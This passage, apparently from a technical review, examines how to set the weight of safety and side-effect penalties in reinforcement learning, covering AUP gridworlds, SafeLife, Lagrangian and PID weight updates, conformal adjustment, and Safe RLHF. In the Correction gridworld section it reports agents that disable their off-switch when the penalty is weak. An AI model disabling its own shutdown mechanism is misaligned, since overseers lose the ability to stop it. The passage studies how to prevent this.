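The post suggests using the impact i of something small, such as making one paperclip, as the unit. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and λ starts at 1/i, no optimal plan can have more impact than making one paperclip. The designer then raises 1/λ by i at each step, so λ goes from 1/i to 1/(2i), 1/(3i) and so on. No step cuts λ by more than half, so a buffer of α = 1 is enough.

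But this search can take a very long time. If the useful plan has the impact of a million paperclips, the search needs about a million steps, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's objection. Halving λ each time would take about 20 steps and rely on the same buffer.

Starting high also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing probably causes a crash when an AI system is driving a car on a highway. A very large λ is then as dangerous as a very small one. The default behaviour would have to be something safer, such as pulling over, and they describe designing such defaults for continuous control as an open problem.

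### Weights in the attainable utility gridworlds

The most informative experiments on the weight of side-effect penalties date from around 2019 and 2020. Their results cover only small agents and the penalties and training methods of that time.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP, the penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, in five small grid worlds. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal within 20 steps, and in the other it earned 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world offered a different side effect, and the researchers subtracted 2 from their own performance score, which the agent never saw, if the agent caused it:

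| World | Side effect |
| --- | --- |
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | bumping into a person |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch |
| Offset | putting the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Interference | stopping a pallet that was already moving |

In Options, the agent caused side effects when λ was small. When λ was above 1, it never reached the goal, as the earlier calculation predicts. At values in between, it reached the goal without trapping the crate, so some weights were both safe and useful. The default weight was 0.67.

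A range of weights that are both safe and useful is easiest to find when the safe route gives up little reward. With the discount factor of 0.996 that the researchers used, a route that takes two extra steps gives up only 0.8% of the reward. The lower end of the range is the reward given up divided by the reduction in penalty, so it is low unless the side effect adds very little to the penalty. With the same penalty, the range would be much narrower in a task where the careless route earned twice as much as the safe one.

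In Correction, the safe outcome is for the agent to leave the off-switch alone and be shut down before it reaches the goal. The basic version of AUP, which learns by trial and error, did this only at weights above 1. At those weights the agent cannot reach a goal in the other worlds, so no single weight worked for this version in all five.

Suppose the auxiliary goal earns 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch in time and collect 249. The penalty is the difference between these totals divided by 249, or about 0.004, which is far too small to discourage the agent.

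Turner and colleagues solved this by changing the comparison without changing the weight. A version that planned with a perfect model looked nine steps ahead and compared what happens if the agent acts once and then waits with what happens if it only waits. An agent that only waits has been shut down by the end of those nine steps, so disabling the switch has a large penalty. This version got the best outcome in all five worlds at λ = 0.67. When it penalised only losses of ability, it failed Correction again. When it compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, it put the vase back on the belt.

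### SafeLife and a more gradual trade-off

These grid worlds have dozens of states each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing unwanted red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward but are often fragile. A side-effect score measures how much the agent has changed them compared with a run where it does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley forbid training on this score because a designer can't list every side effect in advance. Their simple penalty produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios.

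*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random, and a network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers raised λ during training from near zero to a final value, the opposite of the cautious procedure, so the agent could cause harm while it learned. They tried four final values on an easy pattern-creation task, averaging over five training runs on each of three sets of levels:

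| Final λ | Reward | Side effects | Side effects per unit of reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | none |

At λ = 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward and caused about half the side effects. Disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 to the side-effect score, so the agent still disturbed about one pattern every two episodes. Whether that counts as safe depends on what the green patterns stand for.

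Higher weights mostly made the agent do less, without making it more careful. Its side effects per unit of reward were lowest at λ = 0.1 and rose at higher weights. A designer who ran the λ = 0.1 agent in 39% of episodes and switched it off in the rest would get the same average reward as at λ = 0.5, with side effects of 0.86 instead of 0.99.

The averages fall smoothly, but individual runs may still jump suddenly. If each run switches abruptly to inaction at a different weight, the average over 15 runs will look gradual. These weights also aren't comparable with those in the grid worlds, because the SafeLife version of the penalty isn't divided by SCALE.

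Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on this one task and then used them on three others. In a harder version with more green patterns, side effects were 37% lower than without a penalty, but the agent also earned less reward. In pattern removal, side effects fell by only a quarter. In a task where new cells appear at random, they fell by 61% and the reward rose by 11%.

Adding a penalty can't raise an optimal policy's total reward, so the agent without a penalty had not learned the task as well as it could. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. That is encouraging for AUP, but it means that part of the result concerns training and gives little evidence about which weights are safe for an optimal agent.

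### The SafeLife team's own sweep

The SafeLife team also varied the weight on its own side-effect penalty. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by a company that makes software for tracking experiments, reports the results on three tasks. The team scored each agent by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps that the agent took.

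In pattern removal, the weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agent's performance quickly collapsed, and side effects fell to almost nothing only at slightly higher weights, so no weight tested was both safe and useful. This is close to the jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared, although the team doesn't report whether a finer search or longer training would have found something better.

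At weights just above 0.35, the agents did badly on both reward and side effects. An optimal agent gives up reward only in exchange for a lower penalty, so either these agents were badly trained or the training penalty didn't track the side-effect score. Some mismatch is likely, because training on that score was against the rules.

In pattern creation, agents could get a moderately high reward or low side effects but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, which is worse than an agent that does nothing. This result depends partly on how the scoring formula weighs side effects against reward. An agent with a reward of 1 and no time bonus breaks even when its side effects reach 0.375, and a team that cared less about green patterns would have set a different break-even point.

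The navigation result is harder to explain away. The agent only had to reach an exit, and it could go through a region of fragile green patterns or a region of yellow ones that soon regrow after a disturbance. A safe agent should go through the yellow region. Larger weights reduced side effects somewhat, but the side effects remained substantial at every weight, and no agent reliably learned to prefer yellow to green. Varying the discount factor mattered much less.

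The navigation example resembles the chemical plant example. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that disturbing either kind of pattern has similar immediate effects, and only the long-term effects differ. If a penalty treats both kinds alike, the agent can't learn which one to avoid from a change in the penalty's weight.

AUP might do better here because it measures lasting changes in what the agent can achieve. According to a 2021 note in the post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, it should solve much of the side-effect problem for AI below human level when the agent physically handles nearby objects. But the penalty could miss effects on the other side of the world, because they may not change the agent's own abilities at all.

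More recent work shows the benefit of specifying which changes are intended. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) train agents to learn reusable skills, each of which should change one chosen part of the environment. The penalty applies only to changes in the other parts, so even a large weight need not discourage a skill that changes nothing else. Using the same number of skills, these agents reached three times as many states as agents trained without this focus. However, the method works only if someone has already described the environment as a set of separate variables.

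## Fixed and automatically adjusted weights in simulated agents

Researchers have also varied λ on larger simulated robots, where the penalty is a running cost rather than a measure of side effects. Spoor and colleagues trained 2,480 agents on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used test suite. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot moves over a flat floor and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a legged robot runs as fast as it can and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit.

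### A sweep of 25 weights

For each task, Spoor and colleagues tried 25 fixed weights, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten agents at each weight, with different random seeds, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. The other 480 runs compared three ways of setting the weight, at two cost limits per task.

The curves of return against cost have quite different shapes in different tasks. In Circle, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then barely rises, although the cost can go to around 200, so an agent can avoid most of the cost by giving up a little return. In Button, the curve is close to a straight line, so each unit of cost avoided reduces return by about the same amount. Hopper's curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

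The weight needed to meet a cost limit also varies by task. For a limit of 25, it ranges from 0.73 in Push to 4.33 in Button. Tightening the limit to 10 raises the weight to 2.24 in Push and 7.95 in Button.

In six tasks, both return and cost fell steadily as λ rose. In Push and Hopper, return rose slightly over small ranges of λ. Spoor and colleagues suggest that this may come from smoothing the curves across seeds that differed widely.

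### How rescaled gradients change the meaning of λ

The weights in this sweep are not prices like the 1 and 3 of version A. Ordinary training moves the policy's parameters in the direction ∇R − λ∇C, where ∇R and ∇C are the gradients of total reward and total cost. Spoor and colleagues use a rescaled direction from Stooke and colleagues:

(∇R − λβ∇C) / (1 + λ), where β = |∇R| / |∇C|.

Dividing by 1 + λ only keeps the steps from growing with λ. The factor β gives reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1, whatever their units. If every reward grows tenfold, so does β, and the direction of each step stays the same. Stooke and colleagues tested this by multiplying the rewards of a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the learning curves were nearly identical.

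The effective weight on the penalty is now λβ, and β depends on what the agent is currently learning. Suppose a robot in version A always goes around the vase and only has to learn whether to leave the hall. Leaving adds 6 to the reward and 2 to the penalty, so β is 3, and the robot stays in the hall once λ exceeds 1 instead of 3. If it only has to learn how to cross the room, smashing the vase adds 4 to both the reward and the penalty, so β is 1 and the robot again switches at λ = 1.

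With many parameters, the two terms can cancel only if they have the same length, which again requires λ = 1. With exact gradients, an agent trained at a lower weight would keep gaining reward until ∇R reached zero, and one trained at a higher weight would keep reducing its cost. In practice, the agents reached intermediate trade-offs at many weights, probably because their gradients were noisy estimates, β was a running average, and training stopped after 35 million steps. A weight taken from this sweep may therefore not suit an agent trained without the rescaling or trained for much longer.

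### Separating optimal behaviour from training noise

For optimal policies, neither total can rise with λ. The small rises in Push and Hopper don't contradict this, because the agents may have been imperfectly trained, or β may have differed enough between runs that a larger λ did not always give a larger product λβ.

The shape of a return-cost curve can show whether agents fall short of optimal, regardless of what λ means. The best achievable return is a concave function of the budget, so the true curve can only get flatter as the cost increases. Hopper's curve gets steeper above a cost of 300. Some of its points therefore lie below a straight line between two others, and a designer could get a higher return at the same average cost by using a low-cost agent in some episodes and a high-cost one in the rest. Unless the bend is due to chance variation across the ten seeds, some of the Hopper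 agents were well short of optimal.

Spoor and colleagues also ran a smaller sweep on Circle with another training method, soft actor-critic (SAC), using 15 weights and five seeds. The resulting curve showed a worse trade-off than PPO's. If both methods had found optimal policies, the curves would have coincided.

Each point on such a curve still shows that some agent can achieve that combination of return and safety cost, apart from sampling error. A gap in the curve is weaker evidence that a trade-off is impossible, because there may be no weight that selects it, or training may have failed to find it.

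### A weight that acts after training

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* applies the penalty weight after the network has been trained. The network adapts to a new task using the history of its own attempts, without changing its parameters. The researchers multiply the probability of each action a by exp(−λĉ(a)), where λ is the weight and ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of the next step in standard deviations, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If one action's predicted cost is one standard deviation above another's, a weight of 1 cuts its odds relative to the other action by a factor of 2.7, and a weight of 10 cuts them by a factor of 22,000.

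The sweep from 0.3 to 1,000 gave these upper limits for keeping more than 75% of the unpenalised return:

| Environment | Largest weight |
| --- | --- |
| DarkRoom (a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles) | 1 |
| CarGoal, HalfCheetah | 10 |
| PointGoal, Ant | 30 |

Neighbouring weights differ by a factor of about three, so the true limits could be up to about three times higher. (The weight of 0.3 used in CarGoal comes from a stricter rule, under which the return must not be clearly below the unpenalised return. No tested weight met that rule there.)

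Larger weights lowered the return in every environment, but in PointGoal and CarGoal the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose with the weight. The paper proves that, for a given history, a larger λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next step. But this prediction doesn't include later costs, so avoiding a small cost now can lead the agent to larger ones later. The result for optimal policies doesn't apply here, because the network wasn't retrained to maximise reward minus λ times total cost.

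### Gradient updates and why they oscillate

Instead of choosing λ, a designer can set a cost limit d and let the training program adjust the weight:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its total cost C.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if that is negative.
3. Improve the policy a little for the new weight, and repeat.

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. When the policy is optimal for the current λ, the slope of the dual bound is d − C, so step 2 moves λ downhill towards λ*. (This is still usually called gradient ascent, because many authors minimise negative reward, which reverses the bound's sign.) Convergence proofs typically require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. In practice, the policy has only partly adapted when λ moves again.

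Version A with a budget of 4 shows what this delay does. Suppose that the robot smashes the vase with probability q and otherwise takes the detour, so its average penalty is 2 + 4q. After each change of λ, q rises by 0.25 if λ is below the breakpoint of 1 and falls by 0.25 if λ is above it, staying between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the run goes as follows:

| Update | λ | Chance of smashing | Average penalty |
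| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 1 | 6 |

At update 2, the robot is exactly on budget. But λ is still above 1, so the robot keeps getting more careful until it is far below budget. By then λ has started to fall, and the robot later overshoots in the other direction. The cycle repeats every eight updates. The average penalty over a cycle is 4, but six of the eight policies are at least one unit away from the budget.

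The weight λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the penalty. Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in a simulated four-legged robot and recognised it as typical of badly tuned integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. Increasing η made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but large values of η lowered the return because λ jumped between extremes in response to noise.

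Calculating λ faster or more exactly wouldn't remove the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers the weight that minimises λ(d − C) for a fixed policy, with λ between 0 and some maximum. This weight is 0 if the policy's cost C is under the budget d and the maximum if it is over, even if the cost estimate is perfect. Adding a term in λ² is a simple way to smooth this jump. It gives λ = k(C − d) above the budget and 0 below it, for some constant k.

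In version A, smoothing the weight isn't enough if the robot always switches fully to the best deterministic policy. With k = 1, smashing the vase produces a weight of 2 and taking the detour produces a weight of 0, so the robot alternates between the two. With k below 0.5, the weight never reaches 1 and the robot smashes the vase every time. The policy also has to respond gradually, and Yu and colleagues prove convergence only for policies that do. Their full method also uses the costs of the highest-scoring runs, which lets λ rise before the average cost exceeds the limit. In HASARD, a set of tasks played from camera images, the method met the cost budget and earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings.

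### PID control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method, responds to the current error and its trend as well as to its accumulated total. Stooke and colleagues apply it to λ. At each update, with ξ = C − d, their program does the following:

1. Add ξ to a running total I, and reset I to 0 if it becomes negative.
2. Set D to the increase in cost since the last update, or to 0 if the cost fell.
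3. Set λ to K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D D, or to 0 if that is negative.

The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the update is almost the gradient rule. The K_P term raises the weight at once when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls back under. The K_D term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

Version A uses the same K_I = 0.1 and starting point but adds K_P = 0.2. When the penalty falls below 4, the proportional term becomes negative and pulls λ back below 1 much sooner. The average penalty then stays between 3 and 5 instead of swinging between 2 and 6. The remaining swing comes from the robot's coarse steps of 0.25.

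In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a K_P of 0.25 or 1 damped most oscillations over a wide range of K_I. These settings also gave high returns with fewer accumulated violations than the gradient rule alone did at any step size.

Later evidence is mixed. In a small test in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard gradient method oscillated and its last policy broke the constraint, while PID ended far from the best return. Two variants of the gradient method, one with regularisation and one with a form of look-ahead, settled close to the optimum. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that PID adds settings to tune and frequently does no better than the gradient rule. They use a separate weight for each state and a quadratic penalty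 that responds to violations before the weights have adjusted.

### Disturbance rejection and a moving budget

A further variant borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unexplained changes in a system and cancels them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, treat the agent's cost as a moving object that λ pushes downwards. Everything else that accelerates the cost, such as noise or the agent's own learning, counts as a single disturbance f. (Their printed model has λ pushing the cost upwards, but their update rule only makes sense with the opposite sign.) The method has three parts:

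1. Replace the limit d with a moving budget r, which starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly to d.
2. Estimate f from how the cost has responded to past weights. A constant ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts.
3. Set λ to cancel the estimated disturbance and bring the cost back towards r.

Write e for the excess C − r, e′ for its rate of change, and r″ for the acceleration of the moving budget. With gains k and h, the update becomes

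λ = (k + ωh) e + (h + ω) e′ + ωk ∫e dt − r″.

The first three terms are those of PID control. If the budget were fixed, this would be a PID controller whose three gains depend on k, h and ω. The method adds to PID control a moving budget and a procedure for estimating a safe minimum for ω during training.

On CarPush, a simulated driving task, PPO agents were over the cost limit for 68% of training with the gradient rule, 62% with PID and 42% with disturbance rejection. An experiment on another driving task, RacecarGoal, suggests that the moving budget matters most. The full method was over the limit for 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving budget, 54% without ω and 79% with PID. In a test of fully trained PPO agents on Swimmer, the violation rate fell from 28% with PID to 14%.

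### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID-updated weights compared

Spoor and colleagues compared two automatic rules with the fixed weight that, according to their sweep, should just meet each cost limit. In this selection from their results, each cell gives the average return and then the average cost over ten seeds:

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
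| Circle | 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023, 506 | 2,727, 323 | 2,204, 377 |

No method was best in every case. Across the eight tasks and two limits, the gradient rule kept average cost within the limit in 12 of 16 cases, while the fixed weight and PID each did so in 9.

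The comparison is weak evidence about PID in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains (0.0001 for K_P and K_I, and 0 for K_D). With K_P equal to K_I, the proportional term adds no more than one extra update's worth of accumulated error, so it provides almost no damping. K_I was also very small. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, there are 1,750 updates in a run, and an average excess of 20 would raise λ by only 3.5. Goal needed a weight of about 4.7 to meet the limit of 10, so the run may have ended before PID could raise λ far enough.

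Some of the results can't come from optimal policies. In Ant, with a safety cost limit of 25, the gradient rule produced a policy that earned a reward of 3,387 at a safety cost of 27.8. That policy would satisfy a limit of 400, yet agents trained with that limit earned only 2,727. In Hopper, the gradient rule produced a reward of 1,683 under both limits, with safety costs of 25 and 358.

Results often varied widely across seeds. At a limit of 25 in Ant, the fixed weight's return had a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run must have gone very badly. In HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed weight's cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Three runs with a cost of 950 and seven with none would give almost the same figures. We would expect such a split near a breakpoint, where different seeds can end up with different tied policies, but Spoor and colleagues don't publish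 the individual runs. In Circle, the weight chosen for a limit of 25 produced a cost of only 4.8. They attribute this to smoothing a steep part of the curve.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares fixed and adjusted weights on the same trained network, which removes differences between training runs. The adjusted weight, λ, starts each deployment at 0 and receives a gradient update after every episode, up to the maximum found in the sweep. It gave a lower average cost than a fixed weight chosen on training tasks in four of the five environments. But it was often larger than the fixed weight, so the lower cost may come from its size as well as from feedback.

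Ant was the exception. The adjusted weight reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21% with no penalty to 18%, but the average excess in those episodes rose from about 7 to 12.

### Conformal adjustment

The same kind of update can control the harm done by a system in use, even if its policy is far from optimal. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, observe a loss between 0 and 1 after each decision and then apply

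λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the loss rate that the designer is willing to accept. (Their own λ measures boldness instead of caution, so the signs are reversed.) Adding up the changes over T decisions and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT).

This is just arithmetic, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ can't rise above some ceiling, the last term shrinks as T grows, and the long-run loss rate is at most α.

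The ceiling depends on an assumption that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be a weight λ_safe and a number of steps K such that K decisions in a row at or above λ_safe have an average loss no higher than α. K allows for delays, because even a very cautious robot may need several steps to change course. Starting at or below λ_safe, the average loss after T decisions is at most

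α + [(λ_safe − initial λ)/η + K] / T, for T of at least K.

Suppose version A repeats, with a loss of 1 whenever the vase breaks, α = 0.05 and η = 0.1. Each break raises λ by 0.095, and each safe run lowers it by 0.005. Once λ is near 1, each break moves it into the range where the robot uses the detour, and 19 safe runs bring it back down. The robot therefore breaks the vase in exactly one run out of 20. But if the vase fell over in 10% of runs even while the robot stood in the hall, no weight could reduce the break rate to 5%, and λ would rise forever.

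Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe setting may not exist and that showing one does requires knowledge of the particular problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, guarantee one by assuming a baseline action that never causes a loss. Several overseers score each action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times this penalty. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every alternative to the baseline has a positive penalty, some finite weight makes the agent choose the baseline in every state. The bound above then holds with K = 1.

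They tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. One language model rated the usefulness of the actions, and five calls to a weaker model acted as overseers. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline's loss was zero by definition. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

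| Setting | Violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At α = 0.15, the agent committed far fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. The small excess at α = 0.05 is consistent with the formula for a short run. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, if the weight ends only 0.12 above its starting value, the average loss is 1.2 percentage points higher.

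### Repeated small harms and single catastrophes

Conformal adjustment suits harms that are frequent and individually tolerable, such as minor rudeness or a scratched floor, because each one provides feedback and the designer can decide in advance how many are acceptable.

The same feedback comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, because λ responds only after the loss has happened. Every safe decision also lowers λ slightly, so the agent becomes bolder over a long quiet period until something goes wrong. Constraining an average also doesn't rule out a single disaster. In one experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossing a crowded area had to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person, and it collided with people when the step size was too small.

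Setting α to 0 stops λ from falling, but the guarantee then only caps the total loss at (λ_safe − initial λ)/η + K. In version A, with a starting weight of 0, η = 0.1 and K = 1, that allows up to 11 broken vases. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions. Starting above λ_safe with α = 0 would prevent even the first break in version A, but the designer would have to know λ_safe in advance.

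## Gradual change in regularised policies and language models

An exactly optimal policy changes abruptly at each breakpoint, but many trained policies change gradually as the weight rises. One reason is regularisation, an extra term in the objective that rewards the agent for acting randomly or for staying close to an earlier policy. Developers routinely use it when fine-tuning language models.

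### The softmax formula

Suppose the agent makes a single choice a from a finite list, with reward r(a) and penalty c(a). Let p₀(a) be the probability of a under some reference policy, such as a model before fine-tuning. The regularised problem is to find the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) [r(a) − λ c(a)] − β Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)],

where β > 0 sets the strength of the regularisation. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference is uniform, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy of p (a measure of its randomness), so an entropy bonus is a special case.

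The solution is

p_λ(a) = p₀(a) exp([r(a) − λ c(a)]/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for r(a) − λc(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p_λ. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p = p_λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the formula for language models, where a is a whole response to a prompt.

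The formula depends on λ only through λ/β, so a given λ is hard to interpret without knowing β. Any choice with positive probability under the reference policy keeps a positive probability, however large λ becomes.

### How fast the expected penalty falls

Let C̄ be the expected penalty under p_λ. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is −C̄/β, so

d log p_λ(a)/dλ = −[c(a) − C̄]/β.

The probability of a choice therefore rises with λ while its penalty is below the average, and falls once its penalty is above the average. Multiplying by p_λ(a)c(a) and summing over all choices gives

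dC̄/dλ = −(1/β) Σ p_λ(a) c(a) [c(a) − C̄] = −Var(c)/β.

As the penalty weight increases, the expected penalty falls at a rate equal to the variance of the penalty divided by β. Chittepu and colleagues show that, when there are many prompts, the relevant variance is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A prompt whose possible responses all have the same penalty therefore contributes nothing.

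The same steps show that the expected reward changes with λ at a rate of −Cov(r, c)/β. It can therefore rise with λ if less harmful responses also tend to be more helpful. Without regularisation, the expected reward of an exactly optimal policy can't rise with λ. Under regularisation, that limit applies instead to the expected reward minus β times the divergence.

### The vase example as a single choice

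Treat the three outcomes of version A as one choice, with a uniform reference and β = 1:

| λ | Stop | Around | Through | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

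At λ = 1 the variance is 4.11, so raising the weight to 1.01 lowers the expected penalty by about 0.04. At λ = 2 the variance is 0.69, and the same increase has a sixth of the effect.

Gradual change has a drawback. Without regularisation, the robot takes the detour every time at any weight between 1 and 3. With β = 1, the weight must be at least 2.63 to keep the chance of a broken vase below 1 in 1,000, and at that weight the robot stays in the hall in 32% of runs.

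Without regularisation, the detour is not optimal at any weight in version B. At λ = 5/3, stopping and going through both score 0 and the detour scores −1/3. This difference is small compared with β = 1, so the regularised policy gives the detour a probability of 0.26 and the other two 0.37 each. The detour's probability peaks at 0.27 near λ = 1.78, where the average penalty equals the detour's penalty of 2. The detour is never the most likely outcome, because with a uniform reference the most likely outcome is always the one with the highest score.

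The jumps return as β shrinks. This table shows the expected penalty in version A on either side of the breakpoint at λ = 1:

| λ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.37 | 5.93 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.1 | 3.56 | 2.07 | 2.00 |

At the breakpoint, going through and going around stay equally likely, so the variance stays near 4 and the slope is about −4/β. Away from it, one outcome has almost all the probability and the variance nearly vanishes. If we ignore stopping, the robot's probability of smashing the vase falls from 90% to 10% as λ rises by 1.1β. In version B at λ = 5/3, the detour's probability falls to 0.018 when β = 0.1.

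Regularising each step separately makes little difference here. If the reference policy picks uniformly among the actions in each state, it stops half the time and produces each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time. The expected penalty at λ = 1 is then 3.93. Language models are similar, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token divergences.

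### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the original model.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so the penalty weighted by λ also rewards a response for being safer than it needs to be.

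"Safe RLHF" compares seven fixed weights on the safety penalty with a multiplier that adjusts to the average cost, using each to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original model. At weights of 0.01 and 0.5, training favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at 5, 10 and 100 it did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

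The optimum alone can't easily explain this result. With regularisation, the expected cost falls continuously as λ rises, so for any achievable limit there is a fixed weight that meets it exactly. In version A with a budget of 4 and β = 1, that weight is 0.991. If the adaptive multiplier settles at some value, training with the weight fixed at that value has the same optimum. The adaptive multiplier's advantage must then come from gaps in the grid of fixed weights, the effect of a changing weight on the course of training, or differences between GPT-4's judgement and the two trained models. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

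Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also used new prompts, new human labels and newly trained reward and cost models, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of the adaptive multiplier alone.

### Computing the weight before training

The softmax formula makes it possible to estimate the right weight without training at several. With a limit d on the expected cost, the upper bound from the dual problem becomes

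D(λ) = β E[ log Σ p₀(a) exp([r(a) − λ c(a)]/β) ] + λd,

where the expectation is over prompts. The weight that minimises D is the one to use, and we can estimate D from responses written by the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this and then train the language model once, at the resulting weight. They also cover several penalties at once, where the variance becomes a covariance matrix.

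Chittepu and colleagues leave out the training as well. Their system samples 20 responses from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. To set λ, they use 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For Llama-3.2-3B, they computed the weight for a series of cost limits:

| Cost limit | Weight | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
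| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

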